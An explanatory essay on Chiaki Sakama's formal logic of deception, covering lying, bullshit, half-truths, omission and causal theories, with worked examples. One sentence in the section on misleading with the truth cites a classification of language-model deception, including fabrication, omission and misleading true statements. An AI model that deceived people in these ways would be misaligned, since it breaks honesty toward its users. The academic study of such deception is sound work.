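# Sakama's definition of deception in epistemic causal logic

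## What did Sakama's earlier logics of lying and bullshit leave out?

In *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic* (2021), Chiaki Sakama, a computer scientist at Wakayama University in Japan, defines deception as an act by which one agent causes another to have a false belief. The paper states this definition in a formal logic, whose fixed symbols and rules let readers check each inference. Philosophers have argued about lying and deceiving since at least Augustine, but logicians and computer scientists took up the subject much later. One reason they did is that software agents that bargain or trade with one another cannot assume that every message is sincere. These researchers usually use epistemic logic, which deals with what agents know and believe. Sakama adds a way to express that one fact caused another.

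For about ten years, Sakama and several co-authors had been building logics of dishonesty that distinguished lies, bullshit and half-truths. They found it much harder to express formally that an attempt to deceive someone had succeeded.

### Belief, intention and communication

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) set out the fullest of the earlier logics in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, which the *Logic Journal of the IGPL* printed in 2015. They call this logic BIC, after its three operators. For a speaker a, a hearer b and any sentence σ, such as "the shop is open", B_a σ means that a believes σ, I_a σ means that a intends σ, and C_ab σ means that a communicates σ to b. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Nested operators read from left to right, so I_a B_b σ means that a intends that b believes σ.

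B_a σ is true when σ holds in every situation that agent a's beliefs don't rule out. If σ means that the shop is open and a has no idea whether it is, σ holds in some of these situations and not in others, so neither B_a σ nor B_a ¬σ is true. Under the axioms, no agent believes a contradiction, and an agent who believes, intends or communicates something also believes that they do. Communication covers any method of informing someone, in words or not, and it takes effect at once. The authors acknowledge that agents in BIC believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real person does.

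### Four kinds of dishonesty

A lie, in BIC, is

C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

or, aloud: a communicates σ to b, a believes that σ is false, and a intends b to believe σ. A job applicant who cannot do technical writing, and tells the employer otherwise in order to get the post, satisfies all three parts. The definition comes from the philosopher James Mahon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* works from the same conditions. It had rivals, of course. Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, had put twelve definitions from the philosophical literature into symbols to see which held up best. One awkward case led to a variant. A crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells the man that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss cannot hope that the agent will believe this. He can hope that the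 agent will believe that the boss believes it, which gives I_a B_b B_a σ in place of I_a B_b σ.

Neither version requires σ to be false, so a speaker who believes σ is false lies even if σ is true. This causes problems once the definition has to cover whether the lie succeeds.

Bullshit, a category that the authors take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is speech without regard to the truth:

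C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ

A speaker bullshits by communicating σ while believing neither that it is true nor that it is false. For example, a financial consultant paid by the hour might recommend buying stocks without any view on whether this is wise. The consultant need not care whether the client believes the advice, so the definition doesn't require an intention to be believed. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product does care whether the customer believes the praise. For such cases, Sakama and colleagues add the condition I_a B_b σ, that the speaker intends the hearer to believe σ, and call the result intentional bullshit.

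One can also be dishonest by keeping quiet. To withhold information is

¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ

as when an applicant with a criminal record does not mention it, intending that the employer should not come to believe it. Every lie turns out to contain a piece of withholding. Someone who lies that σ believes ¬σ, does not communicate ¬σ (the axioms rule out communicating a contradiction), and, in intending b to believe σ, intends b not to believe ¬σ. That is exactly what it takes to withhold ¬σ.

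The half-truth needs a second sentence, δ, for the wrong conclusion that the speaker wants the hearer to draw. John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. He has. He also believes that the company is close to bankruptcy, and keeps this to himself. Here σ is "John has a permanent position" and δ is "John will have a stable income". John communicates σ, believes it, and intends Mary to believe it. He does not think that she already believes δ, but he does think that she will infer δ from σ. He believes δ to be false, does not tell her so, and intends her to believe it. In symbols, with ⊃ for "if ... then":

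C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b (σ ⊃ δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

In this formula, as in the shorter ones, B_b occurs only inside an I_a or a B_a. The definitions therefore refer to what the speaker wants the hearer to believe, or supposes the hearer believes, but never to what the hearer actually believes. John has told Mary a half-truth even if she sees through him at once.

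This is right for lying, since a lie need not succeed. In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, a review that compares such formulas with the philosophical literature, Heidenreich (2016) gives the example of an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter. The carpenter is not fooled. He would still say that the agent lied, but not that the agent deceived him. Mahon calls "deceive" a success verb, meaning that nobody is deceived unless a false belief results. Sakama and colleagues accept this and conclude that deception differs from all four of their categories, and that a logic for it must be able to express causation and effects. BIC as it stands cannot express them.

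### Why adding the hearer's belief is not enough

The obvious remedy is to keep the speaker's half of the definition and add that the hearer believes σ. Barry O'Neill, a game theorist, had done so in 2003. On O'Neill's definition a deceives b about σ when

I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ B_b σ

that is, when a intends b to believe σ, a believes σ to be false, and b believes σ. The objection of Sakama and colleagues is that the formula can be true whatever a has done. Suppose that the estate agent wants a customer to think the flat newly renovated and knows that it is not. The customer already thinks so, having read it in an old brochure that the agent never saw. The agent has not yet opened his mouth, and by O'Neill's formula he has deceived the customer. The authors call this "rather odd", which seems mild.

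Adding C_ab σ to the formula would require the agent to say something, but it would not require his words to cause the customer's belief. Suppose he says that the flat is newly renovated to a customer who distrusts estate agents and relies entirely on the brochure. Every part of the enlarged formula is then true, yet the agent's words have had no effect. Adding "if a communicates σ, then b believes σ" doesn't help either, because the ordinary "if ... then" of logic is true whenever its second half is true, for whatever reason. To deceive is to bring about one thing through another, and a formula that joins belief, intention and communication with "and", "not" and "if" can only state what is the case, however long it is.

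### Bringing it about

In 2010 Sakama, Caminada and Herzig published a formula for "deception" that did not require the deception to succeed. Heidenreich points out that Sakama called the same formula "half-truth" in a presentation two years later, and plausibly suggests that he had noticed the shortcoming.

Another paper of 2010, by Sakama and Caminada alone, went about it differently. They borrowed from the philosopher Ingmar Pörn a logic of action with an operator E_a, "a brings it about that", and used with it a second operator F_a, "a lets it be the case that". With E_a the agent's doing changes something; with F_a it allows something to stay as it was. The two authors combined these with a classification by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who had separated deceiving by what one does from deceiving by what one fails to do. In all the resulting cases a believes that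 p is false. Either a tells b that p, or a does not tell b that ¬p, and the effect on b is one of four:

| Effect on the hearer | Formula |
|---|---|
| b comes to believe p | E_a B_b p |
| b goes on believing p | F_a B_b p |
| b stops believing ¬p | E_a ¬B_b ¬p |
| b continues not to believe ¬p | F_a ¬B_b ¬p |

Two means and four effects make eight categories, each with or without the intention I_a B_b p. This was a large step because the hearer's state of mind now counts in its own right, and the operators link it to a. The brochure case fits none of these categories because the agent did not cause the customer's belief.

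The scheme is broader than the 2021 definition, though. In the last two rows, b need not end up with a false belief. For example, a may talk b out of a true belief and leave b with no opinion. Chisholm and Feehan counted that as deception, but it does not fit "causes another to have a false belief". Also, the formula in every row includes a's belief that p is false but does not require p to be false.

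### A causal arrow, and the lie that happens to be true

When Sakama and colleagues came back to the matter in the 2015 paper, they offered a sketch. They write p ⇒ q for "q is a consequence of p", and require that whenever p ⇒ q is true, p and q are both true. The reverse does not hold: p and q may both be true without any ⇒ between them, which is just what O'Neill's formula could not express. Deception by lying is then

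LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ

where LIE_ab(σ) abbreviates the three-part definition of a lie. So a lies to b about σ, and this brings about b's believing σ. If the lie takes place and the arrow does not hold, a has attempted to deceive and failed. Intentional bullshit and half-truths get the same treatment. For withholding, the effect is B_b ¬σ: the employer must come to believe that the applicant has no criminal record, which is more than the applicant strictly had to intend. The arrow covers two sorts of hearer, those who acquire the belief because of the lie and those who would have given it up otherwise.

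But the sketch does not require σ to be false. Suppose that a wants b to stay at home and tells b that the last train has gone, believing that it has not. Unknown to a, the train left early. This is still a lie by the paper's account of lying. If b believes it, then LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ is true and a counts as having deceived b, although b's belief about the train is true. (b may have a false belief about what a thinks, but the formula is about σ.) The same section of the paper opens by describing deception as causing a *false* belief, so the formula does not match the description. Adding ¬σ fixes this, but it requires separating the truth of an utterance from the speaker's opinion of it, and *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* has separate terms for the two.

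The other weakness is that the arrow is not fully worked out. Its meaning depends on a selection of possible situations in which the lie takes place, and the authors refer readers elsewhere for its formal properties. They also note in a footnote that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit changes in a hearer's belief better than BIC does.

### Lying as an update

Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, had already treated a lie as an action that changes one state of belief into another, and found it strange that Sakama and colleagues did not do the same. The precondition is that the speaker believes p is false (B_a ¬p), and the postcondition, if the lie succeeds, is that the hearer believes p (B_b p). He deliberately leaves out intention. An announcement of p is truthful if the speaker believes p, a lie if the speaker believes ¬p, and a bluff if the speaker is undecided.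 A bluff is nearly what the 2015 paper calls bullshit.

Suppose, for example, that p is false and a knows this, while b does not know whether p is true but knows that a does. Then b considers two situations possible, one where p is true and a believes p, and one where p is false and a believes ¬p. When a announces p, b discards every situation in which the speaker does not believe what she announced. Only the first situation remains, so b now believes p and believes that a does too, while a still believes ¬p. The rule is the same whether the announcement is truthful, a lie or a bluff. Van Ditmarsch has an axiom to this effect, which says that what b believes after a lie is what b would expect to hold after a truthful announcement.

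Sakama built on this framework in "A Formal Account of Deception", part of AAAI's 2015 symposium *Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines*. Fowler, Thieme and Licato adapted some of its axioms to an existing logic, the cognitive event calculus, in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*. They say Sakama's version requires that the deception succeed and that the hearer come to believe something false, which closes the gap in the BIC sketch. They object that it focuses mainly on credulous hearers, who take every speaker to be sincere, and say that deceiving someone who is bound to believe you is hardly worth investigating. This objection is a little harsh, because the framework also has sceptical hearers, who reject what contradicts their beliefs. The framework needs them because in van Ditmarsch's basic logic, a hearer who already believes ¬p and is then told p no longer considers any situation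 possible, and so believes everything.

However, a belief can follow a lie without being caused by it. In van Ditmarsch's notation, [¡_a p] B_b p means that after a's lie that p, b believes p. This is true of the customer with the brochure, who already believed p before the agent spoke and still does. Requiring that b did not believe p beforehand would exclude this case, but it would also exclude a hearer who was about to give up a false belief until the lie persuaded him to keep it.

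### What the hearer went on

None of the definitions of deception in Heidenreich's review meets all the philosophical conditions, though the eight categories of 2010 are among the three that come closest. Heidenreich finds that they lack a condition on evidence: the deceiver must supply something that is the hearer's reason for drawing the false conclusion. The example is again the estate agent, this time dressed to look experienced. If the customer thinks the agent is an expert because of what a friend said rather than because of the clothes, the agent has not deceived him.

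The formulas mention a's telling b that p, but they don't require that the telling caused b's belief. As Heidenreich writes them, if a believes ¬p and tells b that p, then a brings it about that b believes p. On an ordinary reading of "if", a could have done this another way, such as with a forged certificate, while b ignored what a said. The operator E_a identifies the agent responsible but not the means. In the 2015 paper, Sakama and colleagues had themselves made this complaint about a definition of fraud that used the same operator.

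In 2021, Sakama responds by making the speaker's utterance the cause of the hearer's belief. With E_a, the cause was an agent. In the 2015 sketch, it was the whole lie, so the speaker's private disbelief and intention stood to the left of the arrow along with the words, though b could respond only to the words. Under the new approach, if the friend's remark produced the customer's belief, the remark is the cause and the agent has not deceived the customer. The basic definition then no longer needs I_a, which can instead distinguish one kind of deception. The answer is not quite complete, because a cause of a belief need not be the hearer's reason for it, and Heidenreich asked for a reason. It also works least well for deception by omission, which Sakama keeps, because the speaker utters nothing on which the hearer could base a belief.

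## How does the logic say that an utterance caused a belief?

Sakama takes the formal treatment of causation from AI research on physical actions, such as moving blocks or flipping switches. Researchers there often used state constraints, which rule out certain states of the world as impossible. In *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, McCain and Turner (1997) objected that these constraints don't specify what causes what. For example, a constraint can rule out a lit lamp with its switch up without specifying whether the switch controls the lamp or the lamp controls the switch. McCain and Turner proposed rules about causes instead, and with three co-authors developed them into the version Sakama uses, described in *Nonmonotonic causal theories* (Giunchiglia et al., 2004). This version covers actions with indirect effects, actions with more than one possible outcome, and several actions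 at once.

### Rules and models

A causal theory is a set of rules of the form F ⇐ G, where the head F and the condition G are ordinary logical sentences. Sergot and Craven, in *Logical Properties of Nonmonotonic Causal Theories and the Action Language C+*, read the rule as "if G, then F has a cause". They add that this does not mean "G is a cause of F", a difference that matters a good deal for deception.

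An ordinary "if G then F" implies "if not F then not G", but a causal rule can't be reversed this way. If there is a cause for a lamp to be lit when its switch is down, it doesn't follow that there is a cause for the switch to be up when the lamp is dark.

A candidate state makes every basic sentence either true or false. To test a state X against a theory T, one finds the rules whose conditions are true in X and collects their heads:

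T^X = { F : F ⇐ G is in T, and G is true in X }

X is a model of T if X is the only state in which every sentence in T^X is true. These sentences, the collected heads, are the ones that have a cause in X. So in a model, every sentence that has a cause is true, and together these sentences determine the whole state.

Sergot and Craven illustrate the test with three rules. Let q mean that the switch is down and p that the lamp is lit:

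p ⇐ q

q ⇐ q

¬q ⇐ ¬q

Under the last two rules, the switch's position counts as its own explanation, so the theory needs no other rule to explain it. If the switch is down and the lamp is lit, the heads are p and q. Only that state satisfies them, so it is a model. If the switch is down and the lamp is dark, the heads are the same, but the dark lamp contradicts p, so this state is not a model. If the switch is up, the only head is ¬q, which holds whether the lamp is lit or dark, so neither state with the switch up is a model.

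The switch cannot be up, odd as that seems, because no rule explains a dark lamp. The default rule ¬p ⇐ ¬p makes the lamp dark unless something lights it. Adding this rule makes "switch up, lamp dark" a model as well. In ordinary logic, adding a premise can only remove models, but here adding a rule has created one. This is what "nonmonotonic" means in the titles of these papers.

### Beliefs and utterances as atoms

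Sakama first applied such rules to speech in *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (2017). The paper uses three kinds of expression: Utter for what an agent utters, Bel for what an agent believes, and Hold for what is true. The whole expression "x utters σ at time t", including the time, is shorthand for a single proposition.

Because the paper separates truth from belief, it can classify assertions in two ways. An assertion is "trustful" or "untrustful" depending on whether it is true, and "truthful" or "untruthful" depending on what the speaker believes. The lie about the last train, which happened to be true, is untruthful but trustful. Someone who misinforms a traveller in good faith from an old timetable makes a truthful but untrustful assertion. These kinds of assertion affect the hearer differently, as the theory's models show.

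The 2021 paper writes B_a^t φ for "a believes φ at time t". This is a belief atom, meaning that the logic handles it as one indivisible proposition and cannot look inside it. As far as the bare logic goes, "b believes σ" and "b believes ¬σ" have no more to do with each other than "it is raining" and "it is Tuesday". Any connection needs a rule of its own. For example, with ⊥ standing for a contradiction,

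⊥ ⇐ B_b^t σ ∧ B_b^t ¬σ

ensures that b does not believe both σ and ¬σ in any model. BIC had this built in. With belief atoms, the modeller has to decide how logical the agents are. What Sakama gains is that a belief can now be the head of a rule, exactly like a lamp's being lit, and an utterance can appear in the condition.

The time stamps put the cause before the effect, with the utterance at t and the hearer's belief at t+1. They also prevent cyclic explanations, which causal theories allow, as *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) points out. For instance, the pair p ⇐ q and q ⇐ p has a model in which both are true and each explains the other. Without time stamps, two people could believe a rumour only because each heard it from the other. This cannot happen if every new belief depends on what people said and believed one step earlier.

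### The car seller

Suppose that a seller, a, knows that a car has been in an accident and tells a buyer, b, that it has not. Here σ stands for "the car has never been in an accident", and U_a^0 σ for "a says σ at time 0". The six rules below are an illustrative reconstruction in the style of Sakama's logic, not a quotation from the paper. ⊤ stands for a sentence that is true in every state, so a rule with ⊤ as its condition states a plain fact.

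| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬σ ⇐ ⊤ | The car has been in an accident. |
| B_a^0 ¬σ ⇐ ⊤ | The seller believes that it has. |
| U_a^0 σ ⇐ ⊤ | The seller says that it has not. |
| ¬B_b^0 ¬σ ⇐ ⊤ | The buyer has no belief that it has. |
| B_b^1 σ ⇐ U_a^0 σ ∧ ¬B_b^0 ¬σ | Credulity: if the seller says σ and the buyer does not believe the opposite, the buyer's believing σ at time 1 has a cause. |
| ¬B_b^1 σ ⇐ ¬B_b^1 σ | Default: the buyer does not believe σ at time 1 unless something causes the belief. |

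Five basic sentences give 32 candidate states. The four facts are among the heads collected for every state, so the 30 states that contradict any of them fail. The remaining two differ only in whether the buyer believes σ at time 1.

In the state where the buyer believes σ, the condition of the credulity rule is true, so B_b^1 σ is added to the four facts. The default does not apply. The five heads determine the truth values of all five sentences, and these values match the state, so the state is a model.

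Suppose instead that the buyer does not believe σ at time 1. The condition of the credulity rule is still true, because it concerns only time 0, so B_b^1 σ is among the heads. But the default also applies, which adds ¬B_b^1 σ. No state satisfies both, so this state is not a model. The theory therefore has only one model, in which the buyer falsely believes σ.

Removing the utterance requires replacing the third rule with ¬U_a^0 σ ⇐ ⊤, because deleting the rule would leave neither speech nor silence with a cause, and the theory would have no models. The credulity rule then no longer applies. If the buyer believes σ at time 1, the heads are only the four facts, which are compatible with both belief and its absence, so the state is not a model. If the buyer does not believe σ, the default adds the absence of belief to the heads, and the state is a model.

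Giving the buyer a contrary belief has the same effect. If the utterance is restored and the fourth rule becomes B_b^0 ¬σ ⇐ ⊤, perhaps because the buyer has seen the repair bill, the credulity rule again fails to apply. The only model is then the one in which the buyer does not believe σ, so the seller has still lied but has not deceived anyone.

There is a quicker way to check all this. When every head is a basic sentence or its negation, a state is a model exactly if each such sentence is true when, and only when, the condition of at least one of its rules is true. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* gives this as the "completion" of a theory. For the buyer's belief it comes to

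B_b^1 σ ↔ U_a^0 σ ∧ ¬B_b^0 ¬σ

where ↔ means "if and only if". The three results follow at a glance.

Suppose the credulity rule is replaced by a constraint that forbids any state in which the seller says σ, the buyer has no contrary belief, and the buyer fails to believe σ at time 1. The theory then has no models, because the constraint rules out the buyer's failure to believe σ but provides no cause for the belief. In Sakama's logic, a belief can occur in a model only if the rules provide a cause for it, whereas O'Neill's formula for deception accepted a false belief wherever it came from.

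Each new sentence doubles the number of states, so thirty sentences give more than a billion, too many to check by hand. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* therefore also translates its theories into logic programs for an answer set solver, which searches for the sets of facts that a program's rules support. McCain had found a translation for causal theories with simple heads, and Ferraris, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Representing First-Order Causal Theories by Logic Programs*, extended it to more complex heads. In McCain's translation, the credulity rule becomes roughly "conclude that b believes σ at time 1, unless you can show that a did not say σ or that b believed ¬σ".

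### Was it the utterance?

The credulity rule means only that when the seller says σ to an unsuspecting buyer, the buyer's belief has some cause, which need not be the utterance. Sergot and Craven prove that F ⇐ G implies F ⇐ G ∧ H for any H. So the credulity rule implies a rule whose condition also includes the seller's private knowledge of the accident, and another whose condition also includes the car's being red, though neither fact had any effect on the buyer. To identify what caused the belief, one therefore has to change the facts and recompute, as above, rather than just find a rule whose condition is true. The buyer still believes σ when the seller's private knowledge is removed, but not when the utterance is removed.

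This comparison with silence gives sensible answers in some cases that defeated the older definitions. Suppose that the buyer already believed σ at time 0 because of an old advertisement. The example then needs rules by which beliefs last, and these take the place of the default:

B_b^1 σ ⇐ B_b^0 σ ∧ B_b^1 σ

¬B_b^1 σ ⇐ ¬B_b^0 σ ∧ ¬B_b^1 σ

A belief held at time 0 can now persist without further explanation, and so can the absence of a belief. With these rules the buyer believes σ at time 1 whether or not the seller speaks, so by the comparison the seller did not deceive the buyer. The model alone doesn't show this, because when the seller speaks, both the credulity rule and the persistence rule have B_b^1 σ as their head, and the collection contains it once, with no record of which rule produced it. A definition that required only a true utterance, a true credulity rule and a resulting false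 belief would count the seller as having deceived the buyer.

Now suppose that the buyer was about to give up the false belief, and that a further rule makes the belief lapse if the seller says nothing. The buyer then keeps the belief because of the utterance, so the seller counts as having deceived the buyer, which seems right.

The comparison with silence gives an absurd result when there are two liars. Suppose that the seller and a mechanic both tell the buyer at time 0 that the car has never been in an accident, and that the buyer would have believed either of them. If either one alone had kept quiet, the buyer would still have believed σ, so by this comparison neither of them deceived the buyer. Philosophers who explain causes in this way usually reply that one should first imagine the mechanic silent and then ask whether the seller's words make a difference, which they do. But if we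 imagine the old advertisement away in the same manner, the seller's words make a difference in that case too, although the buyer believed σ all along. The reply therefore needs a restriction on what one may imagine away, and causal theories as such do not supply one.

If the mechanic would have spoken only later, the time stamps make the seller the cause of the buyer's belief in σ at time 1, even though the buyer would have believed σ at time 2 anyway.

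A more basic limitation is that the modeller has to assume credulity as a rule rather than derive it. In van Ditmarsch's framework, a credulous hearer's new belief results from the update, whereas here the modeller writes down that the buyer will believe the seller. The modeller can leave this rule out for a buyer who distrusts estate agents or, for a cautious buyer, add the condition that the agent has shown some papers. But whether there was deception then depends on the rule, and the evidence for that rule must come from outside the logic, from psychology or from knowing the buyer.

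The plain formalism also has no probabilities. A rule that lets the buyer either believe the seller or not gives two models, but the formalism cannot express that one outcome is likelier. It therefore cannot express that the seller's patter raised a buyer's chance of believing σ from 60 to 70 per cent. Most persuasion probably raises the chance of belief in this way rather than guaranteeing it. *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories* (2012) adds probabilities to the 2004 formalism, but if the buyer did come to believe σ, we could not tell from the probabilities alone whether the patter persuaded this buyer or the buyer would have believed it anyway.

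### Knowledge and structural equations

*Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) also combines causation with what agents know or believe. It starts from the structural equations of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a function determines the value of each variable from the values of others. An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes and sets its value directly, much as replacing "the seller says σ" with its negation did above. This approach is related to Sakama's, since *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning* (Bochman, 2023) shows that Pearl's models can be seen as causal theories with defaults.

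In an example from Barbero and colleagues, Billie faces a button and a sprinkler, which works only if someone pushes the button and a circuit is closed. Billie sees that the button is up and the sprinkler off, but cannot see the circuit. Two situations are possible for her, one with the circuit closed and one with it open. Setting the button to "pushed" turns the sprinkler on only in the first, so Billie doesn't know whether pushing the button would have worked. Sakama's logic has no comparable way to state what an agent knows about what would have happened. But Billie's knowledge is a set of possible situations, not a variable in the equations, so nothing in the system can cause it the way an utterance causes a belief atom in Sakama's logic. Deception also requires a second agent and a false belief, while the 2020 logic has only one agent, who is never wrong about the causal laws, and its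 operator is for knowledge, which cannot be false.

In the first system, an agent cannot learn from an experiment, as the follow-up paper *Observing Interventions* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) shows. If she knows something after an intervention, she already knew that the intervention would bring it about. Sarah, for example, could press the button on her new flashlight, which has a flat battery, and learn nothing. The later logic fixes this by listing the variables that an agent can observe, so Sarah sees no light and concludes that the battery needs charging. Sakama's buyer forms a belief from the seller's words only because a rule provides for it, and would come to believe a truth in the same way.

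## Which acts count as deception, and must they be intended?

In the car example, the buyer reacts only to the seller's words. If the seller were guessing or mistaken, the same rule would apply and the buyer would form the same false belief. Sakama distinguishes such cases by whether the speaker says anything and, if so, whether the speaker believes it. This gives four types of deception: by lying, bluffing, truthful telling and omission.

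### The four types

Let σ be the sentence that a utters and φ the false sentence that b comes to believe. In the car example σ and φ are the same, but b may also infer φ from a different sentence σ. In all four types, φ is false, b believes φ at time t+1, and a's speaking or silence at time t caused this belief. The table shows the further conditions each type places on a. Its formulas are reconstructed from Sakama's verbal definitions in the notation used above.

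| Type | Speaker's belief | Anything said? | Speaker's part in symbols | Hearer's false belief | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | a believes that σ is false | Yes, σ | U_a^t σ ∧ B_a^t ¬σ | σ, or a conclusion from it | A seller who knows about the accident says that there was none. |
| Bluffing | a believes neither σ nor ¬σ | Yes, σ | U_a^t σ ∧ ¬B_a^t σ ∧ ¬B_a^t ¬σ | σ, or a conclusion from it | A seller who has never checked says that there was none. |
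| Truthful telling | a believes σ | Yes, σ | U_a^t σ ∧ B_a^t σ | σ if a is mistaken, otherwise a conclusion from it | A passer-by reads a traveller the wrong departure time from an old timetable. |
| Omission | a believes that φ is false | No | ¬U_a^t ¬φ ∧ B_a^t ¬φ | φ | An applicant keeps quiet about a criminal record, and the employer assumes that there is none. |

Given a rule that nobody believes both σ and ¬σ, every utterance counts as exactly one of lying, bluffing or truthful telling. Omission has to mean that agent a says nothing on the subject. Otherwise nearly every liar would also deceive by omission, because in BIC anyone who lies also withholds what they believe to be true.

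Only φ has to be false, so a lie that happens to be true, like the one about the last train, can still deceive the hearer about something else. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards about where his comrade is hiding and accidentally names the right place. If the guards concluded that he believed what he told them, he deceived them about his belief. So it makes little sense to ask whether a deceived b without saying what the deception was about.

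Sakama turns to intention only later in the paper, so "lying" in the table doesn't require the speaker to intend the hearer to believe the lie, whereas lying in BIC did. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a servant called Igor uses a polite formula, telling an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" and expecting the visitor to understand that it is a bad moment. The encyclopedia does not count this as a lie. But if the visitor doesn't know the convention and leaves believing that Madam is out, Igor's statement oddly counts as deception by lying, because the table's definition requires only that he say something he believes false and thereby cause a false belief.

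### Is a bluff a lie?

Sakama's bluffer has no belief either way about what he says. This differs from bluffing in poker, where the player usually knows that the hand is weak. The philosopher Thomas Carson regards bluffing as a type of lying, so for him a successful bluff is a lie that deceives, but Sakama treats it as deception without lying.

Part of the disagreement may be about the word "bluffing". A negotiator who says he will not go below 10,000, when he knows he would take 8,000, is bluffing in the everyday sense but lying in Sakama's. The rest is about what a liar has to believe. According to Heidenreich, most philosophers require the liar to believe that the statement is false. Chisholm and Feehan thought it enough that the liar does not believe it to be true, which would also count Sakama's bluffer, who has no belief either way, as a liar.

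The same acts count as deception wherever one draws the line between lies and bullshit, but Sakama does use the distinction. Heidenreich reports that the earlier papers ranked a speaker's options, with truth first, then withholding information, then bullshit, and lies last. They ranked bullshit above lies because it departs less from what the speaker believes. On Carson's classification, this part of the ranking would disappear.

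One of the encyclopedia's cases fits neither label well. A childless beggar says "All my children need medical attention", and thinks the sentence is neither true nor false because there are no children for it to be about. Since he believes neither σ nor ¬σ, the table classifies him as a bluffer, although he is not guessing about anything. The deception depends on the listener's false belief that the beggar has children, which the beggar never states and knows to be false.

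### Misleading someone with the truth

Icard observes in *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission* (2019) that epistemologists have studied lies far more than misleading inferences and strategic omissions. Sakama classifies all three as separate types of deception.

Truthful telling covers two kinds of speaker. One passes on a mistake, like the passer-by with the old timetable, so σ and φ are the same sentence. The other says something true that leads the hearer to a false conclusion. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the linguistic literature, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Here σ is the sentence about the illness and φ is "Mary has not seen Valentino this week".

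Nothing in the logic leads John from σ to φ unless the modeller adds a rule for it:

B_b^1 φ ⇐ U_a^0 σ ∧ ¬B_b^0 ¬φ

If Mary says σ and John does not already believe that she has seen Valentino, then John's belief that she has not seen Valentino has a cause.

By the definitions in *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts*, both speakers are truthful, but only Mary is trustful, because only her sentence is true. Sakama's criterion for this type is whether the speaker believes what they say. Both do, so it covers both. It would also cover Mary if she had answered without any idea of what John would conclude. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a later classification for language models, puts accurate but misleading statements in a separate category called "pragmatic distortion", alongside fabrication and omission.

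If a correctly believes σ, a cannot deceive b about σ itself. So whenever a speaker deceives by truthful telling, either the speaker is wrong or the hearer has inferred something the speaker did not say.

### How can silence cause a belief?

In a causal theory, this is less of a puzzle than it sounds. The condition of a rule can be any sentence, including one about what somebody did not say. Let φ be "the applicant has no criminal record". The employer's reasoning then becomes

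B_b^1 φ ⇐ ¬U_a^0 ¬φ ∧ ¬B_b^0 ¬φ

or, in words: if the applicant does not mention a record and the employer does not already believe that there is one, the employer's belief that there is none has a cause. With the default that the employer otherwise forms no such belief, the theory has one model when the applicant keeps quiet, and in it the employer believes φ. If the applicant speaks up, the rule no longer applies and the employer does not come to believe φ. The silence makes the difference, just as the seller's utterance did.

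Most silences do not deceive anyone, because most hearers conclude nothing from them. A very cautious employer, for example, would keep an open mind about the applicant and so would form no false belief. The condition that a believes φ to be false also excludes many silences by people who had nothing to reveal.

But these conditions still count too many people as deceivers. Suppose a former colleague of the applicant also knows about the record, hears about the job and does nothing. If the colleague had phoned to tell the employer about the record, the employer would have believed them. A complete rule for the employer's belief would therefore have to mention the colleague's silence as well as the applicant's. When that silence is compared with speaking, the colleague also counts as having deceived the employer, as does everyone else who knew and whom the employer would have believed.

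Heidenreich's evidence condition would help here. If the employer asked about convictions and the applicant skipped the question, the applicant's silence is the employer's reason for believing φ. The colleague's silence gives the employer no reason to believe φ, because the employer was not expecting a call. A causal rule lists both silences in its condition without marking which one the employer relied on. The modeller could leave the colleague out of the rule, but would then be deciding in advance that the colleague's silence does not count.

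Staying silent can sometimes amount to making a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a Californian case in which a prospective juror, Eric Meza, stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. In Sakama's scheme, Meza's silence would count as lying, with the unraised hand as the utterance.

A story by the logician Raymond Smullyan, to which Icard gives a chapter, is harder to classify. On April Fool's Day, his brother Emile announced that he would deceive him. Raymond waited all day for a trick that never came, and concluded that the lack of one had deceived him. But Emile's announcement caused Raymond's belief that a trick was coming, and his inaction only made that belief false. Sakama's type requires the silence to cause the belief, so by that test Emile deceived his brother with the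 announcement.

### When the falsehood travels

Indirect deception, in Sakama's sense, happens when people carry false information from one to another. Suppose that a lies to b, who believes it and tells c in good faith. Three rules describe the chain:

B_b^1 σ ⇐ U_a^0 σ ∧ ¬B_b^0 ¬σ

U_b^1 σ ⇐ B_b^1 σ

B_c^2 σ ⇐ U_b^1 σ ∧ ¬B_c^1 ¬σ

The first and last are credulity rules, and the middle one makes b repeat whatever b believes. With the usual defaults, and with no contrary beliefs in b or c, c believes σ at time 2. If a says nothing, b has no belief to pass on, so c never believes σ. Nor does c believe it if b alone keeps quiet. So a and b both caused c's false belief, a by lying to b and b by telling c what b believed. A definition that only connected an utterance at t with a belief at t+1 would cover b's utterance but not a's.

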